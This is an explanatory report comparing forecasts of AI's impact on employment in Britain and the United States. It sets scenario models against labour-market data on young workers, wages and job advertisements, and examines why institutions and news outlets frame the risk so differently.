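Without AI, unemployment would be 2.9 per cent among cognitive workers and 3.8 per cent overall. Depending on the user's assumptions, the same model produces either 0.1 percentage points of extra unemployment or nearly one in five cognitive workers out of work. This range covers most published forecasts. The modest scenario's effect on GDP is close to Acemoglu's and the OECD's estimates, the substantial scenario's matches what banks and consultancies were predicting in 2023, and the extreme scenario's goes well beyond those predictions.

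Pace is only part of the difference between the scenarios. The share of tasks that people lose on balance is the share of work done with AI, multiplied by the automated part and by the part that new tasks do not replace:

modest: 0.04 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 1 per cent

substantial: 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 7 per cent

extreme: 0.30 × 0.90 × 1.00 = 27 per cent

AI does about 7 times as much work in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but people lose 27 times as many tasks, because the researchers also assumed more automation and fewer new tasks. If AI did 30 per cent of all work but the rates of automation and new task creation stayed the same as in the modest scenario, people would lose 7.5 per cent of tasks, little more than in the substantial scenario. Faster work by people who use AI would free up some more labour. So someone can expect AI to advance very quickly without expecting the extreme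 outcome for jobs.

The unemployment figures also depend on how quickly pay adjusts, and the researchers acknowledge that economists have no agreed value for this. They assumed that the gap between actual pay and the pay at which everyone would have work halves each year. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusted at once, cognitive workers would earn 42 per cent less than without AI, and only 2.6 per cent of them would be unemployed. If it adjusted very slowly, they would earn about 3 per cent more than without AI, but 24 per cent would be unemployed.

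The average wage depends on investment in the same way. In the extreme scenario, it ends up about 10 per cent above its path without AI. If firms found it much harder to add data centres and other capital, the average wage would end up about 9 per cent below that path.

The modest scenario is the hardest to reconcile with recent progress. It assumes that AI's productivity gain per task stays at 35 per cent until 2030. But according to the Government Office for Science, the length of software tasks that leading models could complete grew from 4 minutes to 12 hours in the two years to February 2026. Effects on jobs by 2030 could still be small, but the main reason would now have to be slow adoption, not weak AI.

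The model may also understate the damage in the extreme scenario, because it leaves out the fall in spending when many people lose their pay. In the Government Office for Science's Transformation Economy, that fall cancels almost all the growth, whereas in this model GDP is a third higher than without AI. The model also leaves out robots, which is the main reason the researchers stopped at 2030.

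The Anthropic Institute, which published the paper, is part of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic gains if customers and investors believe that AI will transform the economy, and the researchers measured the current reach of AI from Claude's users and used Claude to help write the paper. Some of their choices work against that interest. They based the productivity gain per task on results from field trials and leading firms, which gave about a quarter of what Anthropic had estimated from conversations with Claude. They also published their equations, and anyone can try other assumptions in *What will our economic future look like?*, an online version of the model. Anthropic's role is a better reason to be careful about which scenario it emphasises than to dismiss the arithmetic.

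The scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek said that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains were growing. The article adds that unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signs.

### Definitions and disagreements about the future

The forecasts that include unemployment can be compared directly. The table applies the American model's extra unemployment to Britain's labour force of 36 million. This gives only a rough scale because the two countries' labour markets differ.

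| Scenario | Extra people out of work in Britain | When |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | about 40,000 | 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | about 290,000 | 2030 |
| Tony Blair Institute, tailwind | 340,000 | At the peak, before about 2045 |
| OBR, technological displacement | about 500,000 | From about 2030, lasting |
| Tony Blair Institute, whirlwind | 1.5 million | At the peak |
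| Government Office for Science, Transformation Economy | about 1.5 million | 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | about 2.9 million | 2030 |
| IPPR, full displacement | 7.9 million | No date |

The IMF, the ILO, the OECD and the World Economic Forum are missing because their figures do not measure unemployment. Different definitions explain the gap between the IMF's 60 per cent and the ILO's 34 per cent for rich countries, most of the gap between the OECD's 9 per cent and Frey and Osborne's 47, and the gap between any exposure figure and a count of lost jobs. A reader can resolve these differences by checking what each body counted.

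One of the other causes of the spread in the table, from 40,000 to 7.9 million people, is when AI is expected to be doing a large share of the work. The Tony Blair Institute puts AI's reach at about half of private-sector tasks, and adoption at 10 per cent of firms by the early 2030s and 90 per cent by 2050. Multiplying reach by adoption, as Korinek and colleagues do with their own figures, gives roughly 5 per cent of work done with AI in the early 2030s, close to the modest scenario, and 45 per cent in 2050, well above the extreme one. The institute's forecast and the extreme scenario therefore differ less in how far AI will reach than in how long it will take, which is about 25 years for the institute and 4 for the extreme scenario.

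Forecasters also disagree about what employers will do with AI, which accounts for most of the gap between the two British think tanks. In Korinek's model, the share of AI's work that people lose on balance ranges from 25 per cent in the modest scenario to 90 per cent in the extreme one. These values are assumptions, because nobody yet has good evidence.

How quickly displaced workers find other jobs is just as uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, divides commentators into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within roughly a decade, the "patient" expect gradual change over several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more opportunities than it removes. Carnegie puts Korinek and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the alarmed camp.

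The patient and the excited can point to history. *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, lists technologies from the printing press to cash machines that people wrongly expected to cause mass unemployment. The alarmed can reply that those machines took over particular kinds of work, so displaced workers could move to other kinds. If AI becomes able to do most office work within a few years, a clerk who loses one office job will find few others that AI cannot also do, and will have to compete for work as a carer or an electrician. That move is difficult. Korinek and colleagues report that in normal times, 19 per cent of unemployed cognitive workers who find a job find it outside cognitive work, and only 10 per cent of managers and professionals do.

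## Which forecasts do the labour-market data support so far?

By late 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States or Britain, and employment had held up in most of the occupations that AI could change. The exception is people in their early twenties, whom American employers now hire less often for jobs exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of this decline in hiring is due to AI.

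### Employment and unemployment

American unemployment fell from 4.5 to 4.0 per cent in the year to November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among graduates aged 25 and over, who do much of the work that AI can help with, it fell from 2.9 to 2.4 per cent. But the number of people in work also fell slightly, by 123,000. The unemployment rate dropped because the labour force, which includes everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by about a million people. If they had all stayed in the labour force but been unemployed, the rate would have risen slightly.

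(6.9 million + 1.0 million) ÷ 171.5 million = 4.6 per cent

Few of them seem to have given up for lack of jobs. In November only 328,000 people said they had stopped looking because they believed there was no work for them.

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that economists disagreed about what this meant. One called the figures "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want a job already have one. Manufacturers, helped by spending on AI, have added 117,000 jobs since December 2025. Financial firms, where many staff do office work exposed to AI, have lost 129,000 since May 2025, though the official figures do not show the cause.

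British unemployment was 4.6 per cent in the three months to September 2026, according to Boursorama's *Royaume-Uni* (2026), a French news report. Two months earlier, the Institute for Employment Studies' *Labour Market Statistics, September 2026* (2026) had reported a rate of 4.9 per cent. Vigar's *Labour Market Briefing* (2026) puts the employment rate at 75.4 per cent, up from 75.1 per cent a year before.

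Young people in Britain are doing worse in the job market. Business Quarter's *Youth employment challenges persist despite quarterly improvement* (2026) puts the number of 16- to 24-year-olds not in work, education or training at 959,000. AI is unlikely to be the main reason. Vacancies are falling, small firms face higher recruitment costs, and hospitality and retail, where many people get their first job, lost 140,000 jobs in a year. Some of the work in these sectors, such as kitchen work, is among the least exposed to generative AI.

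### Exposed occupations as a whole

If AI were displacing workers on a large scale, unemployment should have risen fastest in the most exposed occupations. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), tests this with the index behind the IMF's figures. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among American workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The review also cites the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, which found that employment in highly exposed occupations was fairly stable up to 2025. Employment in jobs that involve a lot of coding has kept growing, though more slowly than before.

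Firms' own reports also suggest that AI has had little effect on jobs so far. About 20 per cent of American firms use AI, according to the Census Bureau, but only 5 per cent of firms report any effect on their number of staff, and those are evenly split between gains and losses. Ramp, a company that manages other firms' expenses, found that employment grew by 10 per cent in the two years after a firm began paying for AI. This does not prove that AI creates jobs, because firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy it, and Ramp's customers include an unusually large share of technology companies.

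In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked data on workers' use of AI to the firms that employ them. They found that AI had changed people's tasks and how they spent their time, but not yet their employment, hours or earnings. However, results for people already in work would not reveal a fall in hiring, such as fewer school-leavers finding jobs.

Employers named AI as a factor in nearly 55,000 American job cuts in 2025, according to a count by the consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in Fortune. That is about 0.03 per cent of American employment. SIEPR thinks some of these announcements are misleading, because firms may be freeing up cash to invest in AI or shedding staff they took on during the pandemic.

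### What employers advertise for

Job advertisements should show a change before employment does, since a firm can stop recruiting long before it dismisses anyone. Liu reported that Kirti, speaking at the IMF's annual meetings in October 2026, said hiring demand had fallen by about 10 per cent in jobs where AI is more useful. Lee (2026) describes the research behind this figure in *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서*, a Korean blog post. The IMF's economists collected about 40 million online advertisements from 19 Asian economies, up to April 2026. They compared occupations with high and low exposure to AI within the same country, industry and month, and controlled for whether people could do the job from home. Advertisements for the two groups moved together until ChatGPT appeared, and those for the more exposed group fell behind in 2024 and 2025.

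The 10 per cent is therefore a gap between two groups of jobs. If advertisements for less exposed jobs had risen by 10 per cent, those for exposed jobs would have barely changed.

1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99

The gap opened at about the time AI became able to do tasks that take a person an hour, but it did not widen further once AI could do tasks that take a day. The IMF's economists concluded that AI is changing work more than removing it. They also found that about 5 per cent of workers change occupation in a year, with no sign of a move towards jobs less exposed to AI. Only about 6 per cent of firms asked for AI skills, but those firms' hiring grew faster.

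In the United States, the New York Fed (2026) found little sign that AI had caused a distinct fall in job advertisements. Its measure of exposure to AI is much narrower than the IMF's, with 40 per cent of workers having no exposure and fewer than 10 per cent scoring 0.4 or more. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, a summary of Federal Reserve research, also reports no significant overall effect on advertisements in firms that adopted AI. Those firms may have advertised fewer of some jobs and more of others. If a firm advertises for a salesperson instead of a programmer, its total stays the same, but the IMF's comparison between occupations would show the change.

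### The IMF's "one in ten"

Another IMF figure of about 10 per cent is easy to confuse with Kirti's. In *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that roughly one in ten job advertisements in advanced economies asks for at least one skill that was rare or did not exist about a decade earlier. The share in emerging markets is about half that. More than half of these new skills are in information technology, such as using cloud platforms, and only some of those involve AI. The figure does not measure how many jobs AI has changed or how many require AI skills. In Brazil and South Africa, fewer than 2 per cent of advertisements mention AI skills.

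Jaumotte and colleagues then studied how demand for new skills affected wages and employment in American commuting zones (areas within which people travel to work) from 2013 to 2023. Employers may ask for new skills because an area is already booming, so the researchers predicted each area's demand from its mix of occupations in 2000 and from the skills employers in California and Britain were asking for in 2013. A one-percentage-point rise in the share of job advertisements asking for new skills increased wages by 2.3 per cent and employment by 1.3 per cent. In Germany, where they could study only 2019 to 2023, the same rise increased wages by 0.9 per cent and did not clearly change employment.

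Greater demand for AI skills, by contrast, brought no overall gain in employment. Five years after these skills appeared, employment in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity was 3.6 per cent lower in areas with more demand for AI skills than in other areas. This fits the IMF's own division of exposed jobs by complementarity, which has rarely been tested. But an effect measured after five years must come mostly from the machine learning of the 2010s, because ChatGPT was barely three years old when the note came out.

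### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on young people comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses monthly records of individual workers from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment in each group, by age, since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

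In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, an update with data to June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Employment in this age group fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three.

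0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in jobs that AI affects less. More experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers found no economy-wide displacement.

By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper reported 13 and 16 per cent, but those figures come from a stricter calculation that also adjusts for changes at each firm, so comparing 13 with 19 would exaggerate how quickly the gap has changed.

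The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people and less from dismissals. It is largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where they mostly use it to assist their own work, employment is flat or rising. Young people have also lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in those that rely on knowledge from practice. Among the imaginary bookkeepers, there might be fewer trainees entering receipts but as many senior staff advising on loans as before.

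Other researchers have found similar patterns. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's study of junior staff, based on American CVs and job advertisements, and SIEPR mentions similar results for hiring in Britain. Government records of American employment also broadly match the pattern by age and industry.

In a September paper, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the official household survey to examine unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. They chose the summer because new graduates' unemployment is especially high then, and 2026 because it might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to appear. The rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared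 with the rates for older graduates or for young people without a degree. Including people who want a job but are not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate showed no significant increase in 2026 either.

Both findings could be right. A graduate who fails to get a programming job may work in a shop or go back to university, which lowers employment in exposed occupations without adding to unemployment. The national survey also includes far fewer young workers than ADP's records, so it could miss a moderate change.

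### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue that the timing rules out AI as the main cause of the weakness in junior hiring. In the payroll data, the decline starts in the month ChatGPT came out, and nearly half of it had happened by June 2023, when few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot. They place the true turning point even earlier. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), they blame the American central bank, the Federal Reserve, which raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. The timing objection is strong, although Google sells AI and may welcome this conclusion.

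Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen partly accepted it in a February 2026 reply. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* compares workers within the same firm in the same month. If expensive loans led a firm to cut its less exposed young staff by 10 per cent, and it cut its young programmers by 25 per cent, only the difference would count as a possible effect of AI.

0.75 ÷ 0.90 = 0.83, a relative fall of 17 per cent

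With this control, the decline among young workers in exposed jobs becomes significant only in 2024. The researchers concluded that other causes explain at least part of the earlier decline.

They also checked whether the jobs most exposed to AI are the ones that suffer most from high interest rates. On average, more exposed jobs are less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. Exposed young workers did worse than average both in occupations that are sensitive to rates and in those that are not. The interest-rate data cover broad occupations and do not distinguish by age, so they could hide a stronger effect of rates on young programmers. But the gap has kept growing long after rates peaked.

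If technology companies overhired during the pandemic and then cut back, that can explain only part of the pattern. By November 2022, the position of exposed young workers relative to others had already returned to about its pre-pandemic level. It has since fallen below that level, and the gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded.

Remote work is harder to rule out as a cause. Beginners are difficult to train remotely, so firms whose staff work from home may prefer experienced workers. A study summarised by the staffing firm 4 Corner Resources attributes 64 per cent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work. Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1 per cent in 2017–19 to 3.7 per cent in 2022–25, while among older graduates it fell slightly. Fairlie and Wu also found some link in 2026 between unemployment and whether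 people could do the job remotely. AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home, so the two causes are hard to separate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after controlling for remote work.

The researchers list several weaknesses in their own evidence. The gap shrinks when they account for education, which suggests that part of it reflects weaker demand for graduates in general. Some of the difference in trends predates generative AI. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. After improvements to the data, the estimates that control for each firm's hiring became more sensitive to the exact method. The researchers describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

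Two June 2026 publications from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis explain young workers' difficulties differently. *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* attributes them to a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which firms rarely dismiss anyone but create few openings. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* estimates that AI-linked changes in demand account for a third of the rise in their unemployment rate and 45 per cent of the fall in the share who have jobs. AI probably explains little of the fall in young people's employment before 2024 and some of it since, but nobody has yet established how much.

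### Pay

Firms that save time with AI might hold down pay without cutting jobs. Edlich and Slok (2026) tested this in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a July paper from the investment company Apollo, using data on 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025. They measured exposure to AI by what people ask Claude to do. After 2023, real wage growth in highly exposed occupations was 6.7 per cent lower than in the others, but they detected no effect on employment. They estimate that 5.8 million workers lose a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7 per cent of a $72,000 salary.

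Most of the effect falls on low earners. The loss is 10.7 per cent in the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3 per cent among service workers, while top earners show no significant effect. That is strange for a technology that mainly does office work. Pay at the bottom rose unusually fast just after the pandemic, and the loss may reflect the end of that rise.

The payroll records show the opposite pattern, with lower employment of young workers and little change in base pay. ADP's figures exclude bonuses and shares, and the two studies use different measures of exposure and different age groups, so neither refutes the other. Rainey reports that American hourly earnings overall rose by 3.0 per cent in the year to November 2026 while inflation was 3.7 per cent, but this fall in real pay affects exposed and unexposed workers alike.

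### How each kind of forecast has fared

| Forecast or scenario | What it implies for late 2026 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| IMF and ILO exposure figures | Nothing dated | The ranking fits young workers, not the workforce as a whole |
| IPPR, full displacement | Nothing, because it has no date | The British employment rate has risen slightly |
| Tony Blair Institute, tailwind | Few redundancies so far | Consistent |
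| World Economic Forum, AI's part | Gains and losses nearly equal | Consistent with what American firms report |
| Korinek and colleagues, all three scenarios | Small differences until the end of 2027 | Too early to tell |

No data could refute the estimate that 60 per cent of jobs in rich countries are exposed to AI, but data can show whether exposure predicts which workers fare worse. It has not done so across all American workers, but it has among people in their early twenties, and whether AI does a job or assists the person doing it predicts more than exposure alone. These findings support the distinction the IMF and the ILO draw between kinds of exposed jobs better than they support the total number of exposed jobs.

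IPPR did not present its worst case as a prediction, so Britain's 4.6 per cent unemployment rate does not disprove it. In a smaller version, 1.5 million jobs are lost to the AI available in early 2024. Those losses could have begun by now, but the scenario assumes that every employer uses AI, and only 30 per cent of British businesses did in September 2026. The figures cannot show what would happen if the rest adopted it.

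Forecasts of small effects fit the data best, but this is a weak test. The modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues would put about 40,000 more people out of work in Britain by 2030, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Britain's unemployment rate is published to one decimal place, and a tenth of a point is 36,000 people. The Tony Blair Institute's forecast, which is gradual, and the extreme scenario, which is sudden, both allow for little change in the labour market in 2026.

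Most of these studies end before firms had much time to reorganise around AI that could do a day's work, which was new in 2026. In the IMF's Asian data, the gap in job advertisements stopped widening as AI improved, which gives some reason to doubt that better AI quickly leads to fewer jobs. But firms can take years to change how they work, so the pause may reflect slow adoption rather than a lasting limit on AI's effect.

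In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei made an alarming forecast with a date, saying that AI could wipe out about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The gap for young workers in exposed American occupations grew by four percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36 per cent by May 2030, which is short of half even if AI were the only cause. Amodei's forecast would therefore require the decline to accelerate, as he expects. Any acceleration should be visible in the monthly payroll data well before 2030.

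## Why do some bodies speak of a catastrophe and others not?

Alarming language about AI and jobs does not vary with the size of the forecasts. The IMF's Georgieva has compared AI to a tsunami at least three times, while the IMF's figure stayed at 40 per cent of jobs. Journalists wrote of an "apocalypse" in Britain after IPPR published scenarios ranging from no lost jobs to 7.9 million. The World Economic Forum forecast a net gain in jobs, and news organisations disagreed about whether the gain would come because of AI or despite it.

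The differences could come from who is speaking, the body's purpose, the policies it wants, the result it puts first, or how editors present that result. Some speakers may also expect AI to improve faster than others do. Each explanation fits only some of the cases.

### The IMF's tsunami

Georgieva's first post on the subject, *AI Will Transform the Global Economy* (2024), was hopeful on balance. She expected AI to worsen inequality in most scenarios, but wrote that roughly half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies might benefit from it. In an interview that month, published as AFP's *IMF chief says AI holds risks, ‘tremendous opportunity’ for global economy*, she mentioned both the risk to jobs and the chance to raise productivity, but four months later she compared AI's effect on jobs to a tsunami.

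| Date | Occasion | What she said or wrote about AI and jobs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Post on the IMF's website | It is "still within our power to ensure it brings prosperity for all" | None |
| May 2024 | Event in Zurich | AI is hitting the labour market "like a tsunami" | Two years |
| January 2026 | Panel in Davos | For newcomers, AI is "like a tsunami hitting the labor market" | None |
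| 12 October 2026 | Event in Bangkok | "It is a slow-moving tsunami", but a tsunami nonetheless | "Over time" |
| 15 October 2026 | Post on the IMF's website | So far there is "no apparent impact on the job market" | None |
| 16 October 2026 | Panel in Bangkok | "The net impact is positive" | None |

The deadline in the second row comes from Reuters' *Artificial intelligence hitting labour forces like a "tsunami"* (2024), which reports that Georgieva told the Zurich audience AI was likely to affect 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, and 40 per cent worldwide, within two years. The IMF's research has no such deadline, and Confino's article on the same event, *AI will hit the labor market like a ‘tsunami,’ IMF chief warns* (2024), doesn't mention one. The two years ended in May 2026, and nobody can say whether the prediction came true, because "affect" could mean anything from writing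 emails faster to losing a job.

Neither the figure nor the policies she wanted can explain the change in her language. In January 2024 she asked for social safety nets and retraining. In October 2026 she asked for unemployment insurance and retraining, along with tax systems that neither favour nor impede automation too much.

New evidence explains part of the change. At Davos, Fortune reported, she was talking about young people, whose first jobs consist largely of tasks that AI can take over. By then Brynjolfsson and colleagues had published their first payroll results on young workers, and the IMF had found lower employment in vulnerable occupations. But she first spoke of a tsunami in May 2024, before any of this research appeared.

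The setting seems to matter more. Both of her posts are measured, and she made all three tsunami comparisons on stage. Colleagues who know the research probably review a post for the IMF's website, but not a spoken remark. Not everything she said aloud was alarming, though, and reporters chose what to pass on. Fore (2026) reports in *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming* that on 12 October she also told people to "burst the myth that AI is shrinking demand for people". She said AI was shifting that demand for now, though this might change. Fore, The Irish Times and Human Resources Director's *Get ready for an AI Tsunami hitting jobs* (2026) all mentioned the tsunami in their headlines but left out her remark about the myth.

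Her statements that week are more consistent than they seem. In Kurtenbach's *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026), she explains that some jobs will change or appear, repetitive work will disappear, and people who profit from the investment boom will spend money on services. The total number of jobs can therefore grow while graduates who would once have gone into routine professional work end up "serving coffee in Starbucks". She worries about who gets the good jobs. "Tsunami" suggests a general loss of jobs, which she did not forecast.

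She also gave some of her supporting numbers less precisely in speech. Kurtenbach reports her saying that about 10 per cent of jobs might be transformed or newly created. She was probably referring to the IMF's finding that one in ten job advertisements in advanced economies requires a new skill, which is a much smaller claim.

### From IPPR's release to the headlines

The word "apocalypse" entered the British coverage through IPPR's March 2024 release, which said that a "job apocalypse" was not inevitable. Jung, the project's senior economist, repeated the phrase in his quotation. *AI 'apocalypse' could wipe out 8 million jobs in the U.K.* (Anghel, 2024), a Bloomberg story that Fortune republished, has the word in its headline but Jung's denial in the text, so someone who read only the headline would have missed the denial.

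The worst case also became more certain on the way from the report to the news.

| Source | How it presents the 7.9 million |
|---|---|
| IPPR's full report | An extreme case, "merely for illustrative purposes" |
| Title of IPPR's release | "Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI unless government acts" |
| Text of the release | "A real possibility" if the government does nothing and companies do as they like |
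| Bloomberg's headline | AI "could wipe out 8 million jobs" |
| Bloomberg's text | Without policy changes, AI "will wipe out 8 million jobs" |

The catastrophe framing began with IPPR's press office, which used the most extreme scenario in the release's title and called the scenarios illustrative only well below it. IPPR could just as fairly have used its best case and written that AI might add £306 billion a year to the economy with no job losses if the government acted. The journalist, Anghel, then changed "a real possibility" to "will". She also described only the best and worst cases, leaving out the central one, in which 4.4 million jobs are lost and the economy is larger.

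Her headline also says that women and Generation Z are most at risk, which mixes IPPR's two sets of scenarios. The 8 million figure is for the later wave, when firms have connected AI to their other software and it increasingly affects higher earners too. IPPR's explanation of why women and young people are most exposed applies to the first wave, which has a worst case of 1.5 million. The release makes this mistake easy because the bullet point directly under the 8 million in the title is about back-office, entry-level and part-time jobs, and about women, with no mention of which wave it describes.

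Readers can misunderstand the timing in the same way. None of IPPR's scenarios has a date, but Jung said in the release that generative AI could transform knowledge work "over the next five years". A hurried reader could easily conclude that 8 million jobs would be lost by 2029.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told Anghel that the research was "hugely speculative". That is a fair criticism of the 8 million figure if it is read as a prediction, though IPPR had not called it one. The department also had its own reason to object, because the government was promoting AI and had just announced £800 million for technology in public services.

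### Because of AI, or despite it

On 3 December 2026 the World Economic Forum introduced its new jobs report by announcing a net gain of 89 million jobs and warning, in the same sentence, that one worker in seven may miss out. AI accounts for only 0.4 million of the 89 million.

The German news agency dpa nevertheless began its story, *Bis 2032 weltweit 89 Millionen neue Jobs* (2026), by attributing the whole gain to the upheaval that AI is causing at work, although a subheading further down says that most of the jobs will not come from AI. The Austrian agency APA's version, on the website of the magazine *trend*, keeps dpa's opening sentence but drops the subheading, and the summary for search engines refers to 89 million new jobs "through AI". A financial website used the headline *Umwälzungen durch KI* (2026), or "Upheavals through AI".

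Other editors had AI working in the opposite direction. The English headline was Euronews' *WEF projects 89 million more jobs by 2032 despite AI disruption* (2026). In German, the broadcaster went through three headlines in less than eight hours:

- 06:30, *WEF prognostiziert bis 2032 trotz KI-Wandel 89 Millionen zusätzliche Jobs* (2026), with the gain coming "despite AI change"
- 11:03, *Weltwirtschaftsforum* (2026), with a subtitle that has it coming "despite AI"
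- 14:09, a version that leaves AI out and says that companies expect a net gain

Only the last is accurate. "Through AI" exaggerates AI's contribution more than 200-fold, and "despite AI" implies that AI will reduce the total, when employers expect it to add slightly. The Forum's summary may have encouraged both mistakes, because it describes AI as the largest single cause of both new and lost jobs, and a reader who remembers only half of that could misjudge its net effect.

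The error in the dpa story was an optimistic one, so a taste for bad news can't fully explain how editors choose. Haste and the need to fit a report on five trends into one sentence probably explain more. Readers matter as well. Tilo (2026), in *1 in 7 workers at risk despite 89m net jobs gain*, wrote for personnel managers, who are responsible for training, and led with the workers who will miss out on it. In October the same magazine had run a headline telling readers to get ready for a tsunami, but the article itself was much more careful. It traced the 40 per cent to the 2024 research and explained that about half of the exposed jobs in rich economies could benefit.

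Coverage of the three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, which the Anthropic Institute published in September, varied in the same way. The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, ran *What happens to jobs if AI gets very good, very fast?* (Jassem, 2026), a title that includes the condition on which the result depends. The article's web address, which may preserve an earlier headline, omits this condition and describes AI as possibly wiping out one in five white-collar jobs in four years. That figure comes from the extreme scenario, in which cognitive jobs fall by 21.5 per cent. They fall by 0.5 per cent in the modest scenario, and the researchers did not give a probability for either. The Axios headline about the same paper mentions neither jobs nor losses.

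### Office, mandate and members

People who run an institution speak differently from those who do its research. Pizzinelli and colleagues warned that their index was unsuitable for a headline figure, but Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, used it for one. In the same week that she compared AI to a tsunami, Kirti presented the IMF's finding in Bangkok that AI is changing work in Asia more than removing it. Researchers have to defend each number to other researchers, while the head of the IMF has a few minutes on a stage to get finance ministers to act.

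Georgieva's warnings reflect the IMF's mandate. The IMF monitors public finances, and she wrote in October that AI could "reduce labor income, increase inequality, and erode the tax base". Fore reports her argument that job losses would reduce spending and therefore tax revenue. The OBR, which also studies budgets, has a similar worry but expresses it without imagery, so the mandate explains her subject better than her tone.

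The World Bank, the IMF's sister institution, lends to developing countries for long-term projects. Its president, Ajay Banga, was at the same meetings but was much less alarmed. In IANS's *AI can empower India's farmers, says World Bank chief* (2026), published a week earlier, he said that AI threatens jobs less immediately in developing countries than in advanced ones. He gave the example of a service that lets women farmers in Uttar Pradesh diagnose crop diseases with a basic mobile phone. On the day of Georgieva's tsunami remark, he called mass layoffs in emerging markets possible but not yet proven, according to Lenta.ru's Russian news report *Глава Всемирного банка оценил угрозу массовых увольнений из-за ИИ* (2026).

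Banga is more concerned about the number of young people reaching working age. According to IANS's *Banga to set out World Bank's jobs-first vision at annual meetings* (2026), he wants the Bank to concentrate on employment because 1.2 billion young people will turn 18 in the next 15 years. That is about 400 million every five years, more than four times the net gain in jobs that the World Economic Forum's employers expect worldwide by 2032. Many of these young people will not look for work at once, and older workers will retire, but the comparison shows why AI is not his main concern. He also promotes what the Bank calls "small AI" in emerging markets, meaning practical tools for schools, clinics and farms, and this would be harder if he spoke of a catastrophe.

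Banga's and Georgieva's views are compatible, since they were mostly talking about different countries. The IMF estimates that 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, compared with 26 per cent in low-income countries. Banga may still be too relaxed about low-income countries, because the ILO found that their exposed office jobs are few but among the best available.

Others at the meetings took positions in between. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, compared AI to freer trade, which was beneficial overall but took away the livelihoods of many millions of people. China Daily's *Fed chief warns of 'bumpy' AI ride as job impact unclear* (2026) places the head of the American central bank in this group too. Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, was firmer on one point, calling the evidence of falling demand for graduates in their first jobs "already very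 clear". All of them run public institutions, so high office does not by itself produce alarming language.

British officials have been the most reluctant to give numbers. Two years after the science department called IPPR's research speculative, the Government Office for Science published two scenarios with unemployment at or above recession levels, but did not estimate how many jobs would be lost. Officials may have wanted to avoid frightening voters by giving newspapers a figure like "3 million" to print. But they may have thought the evidence too weak to support a number, and the government's own AI unit had called it weak in January. The government has not hidden the possibility of high unemployment, since the scenarios are public and bleaker than most of what ministers' advisers have published on jobs.

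### The policy a speaker wants

IPPR and the Tony Blair Institute started from almost the same estimate of the time AI could save, but each describes the effect on jobs in a way that fits its recommendation. IPPR's title ends with "unless government acts", and IPPR calls for a job-centric industrial strategy in its release. Warning of a large, avoidable loss is the natural way to argue for such a strategy. The Tony Blair Institute wants faster adoption, and chose as its main case one in which unemployment rises by 340,000 and then falls back.

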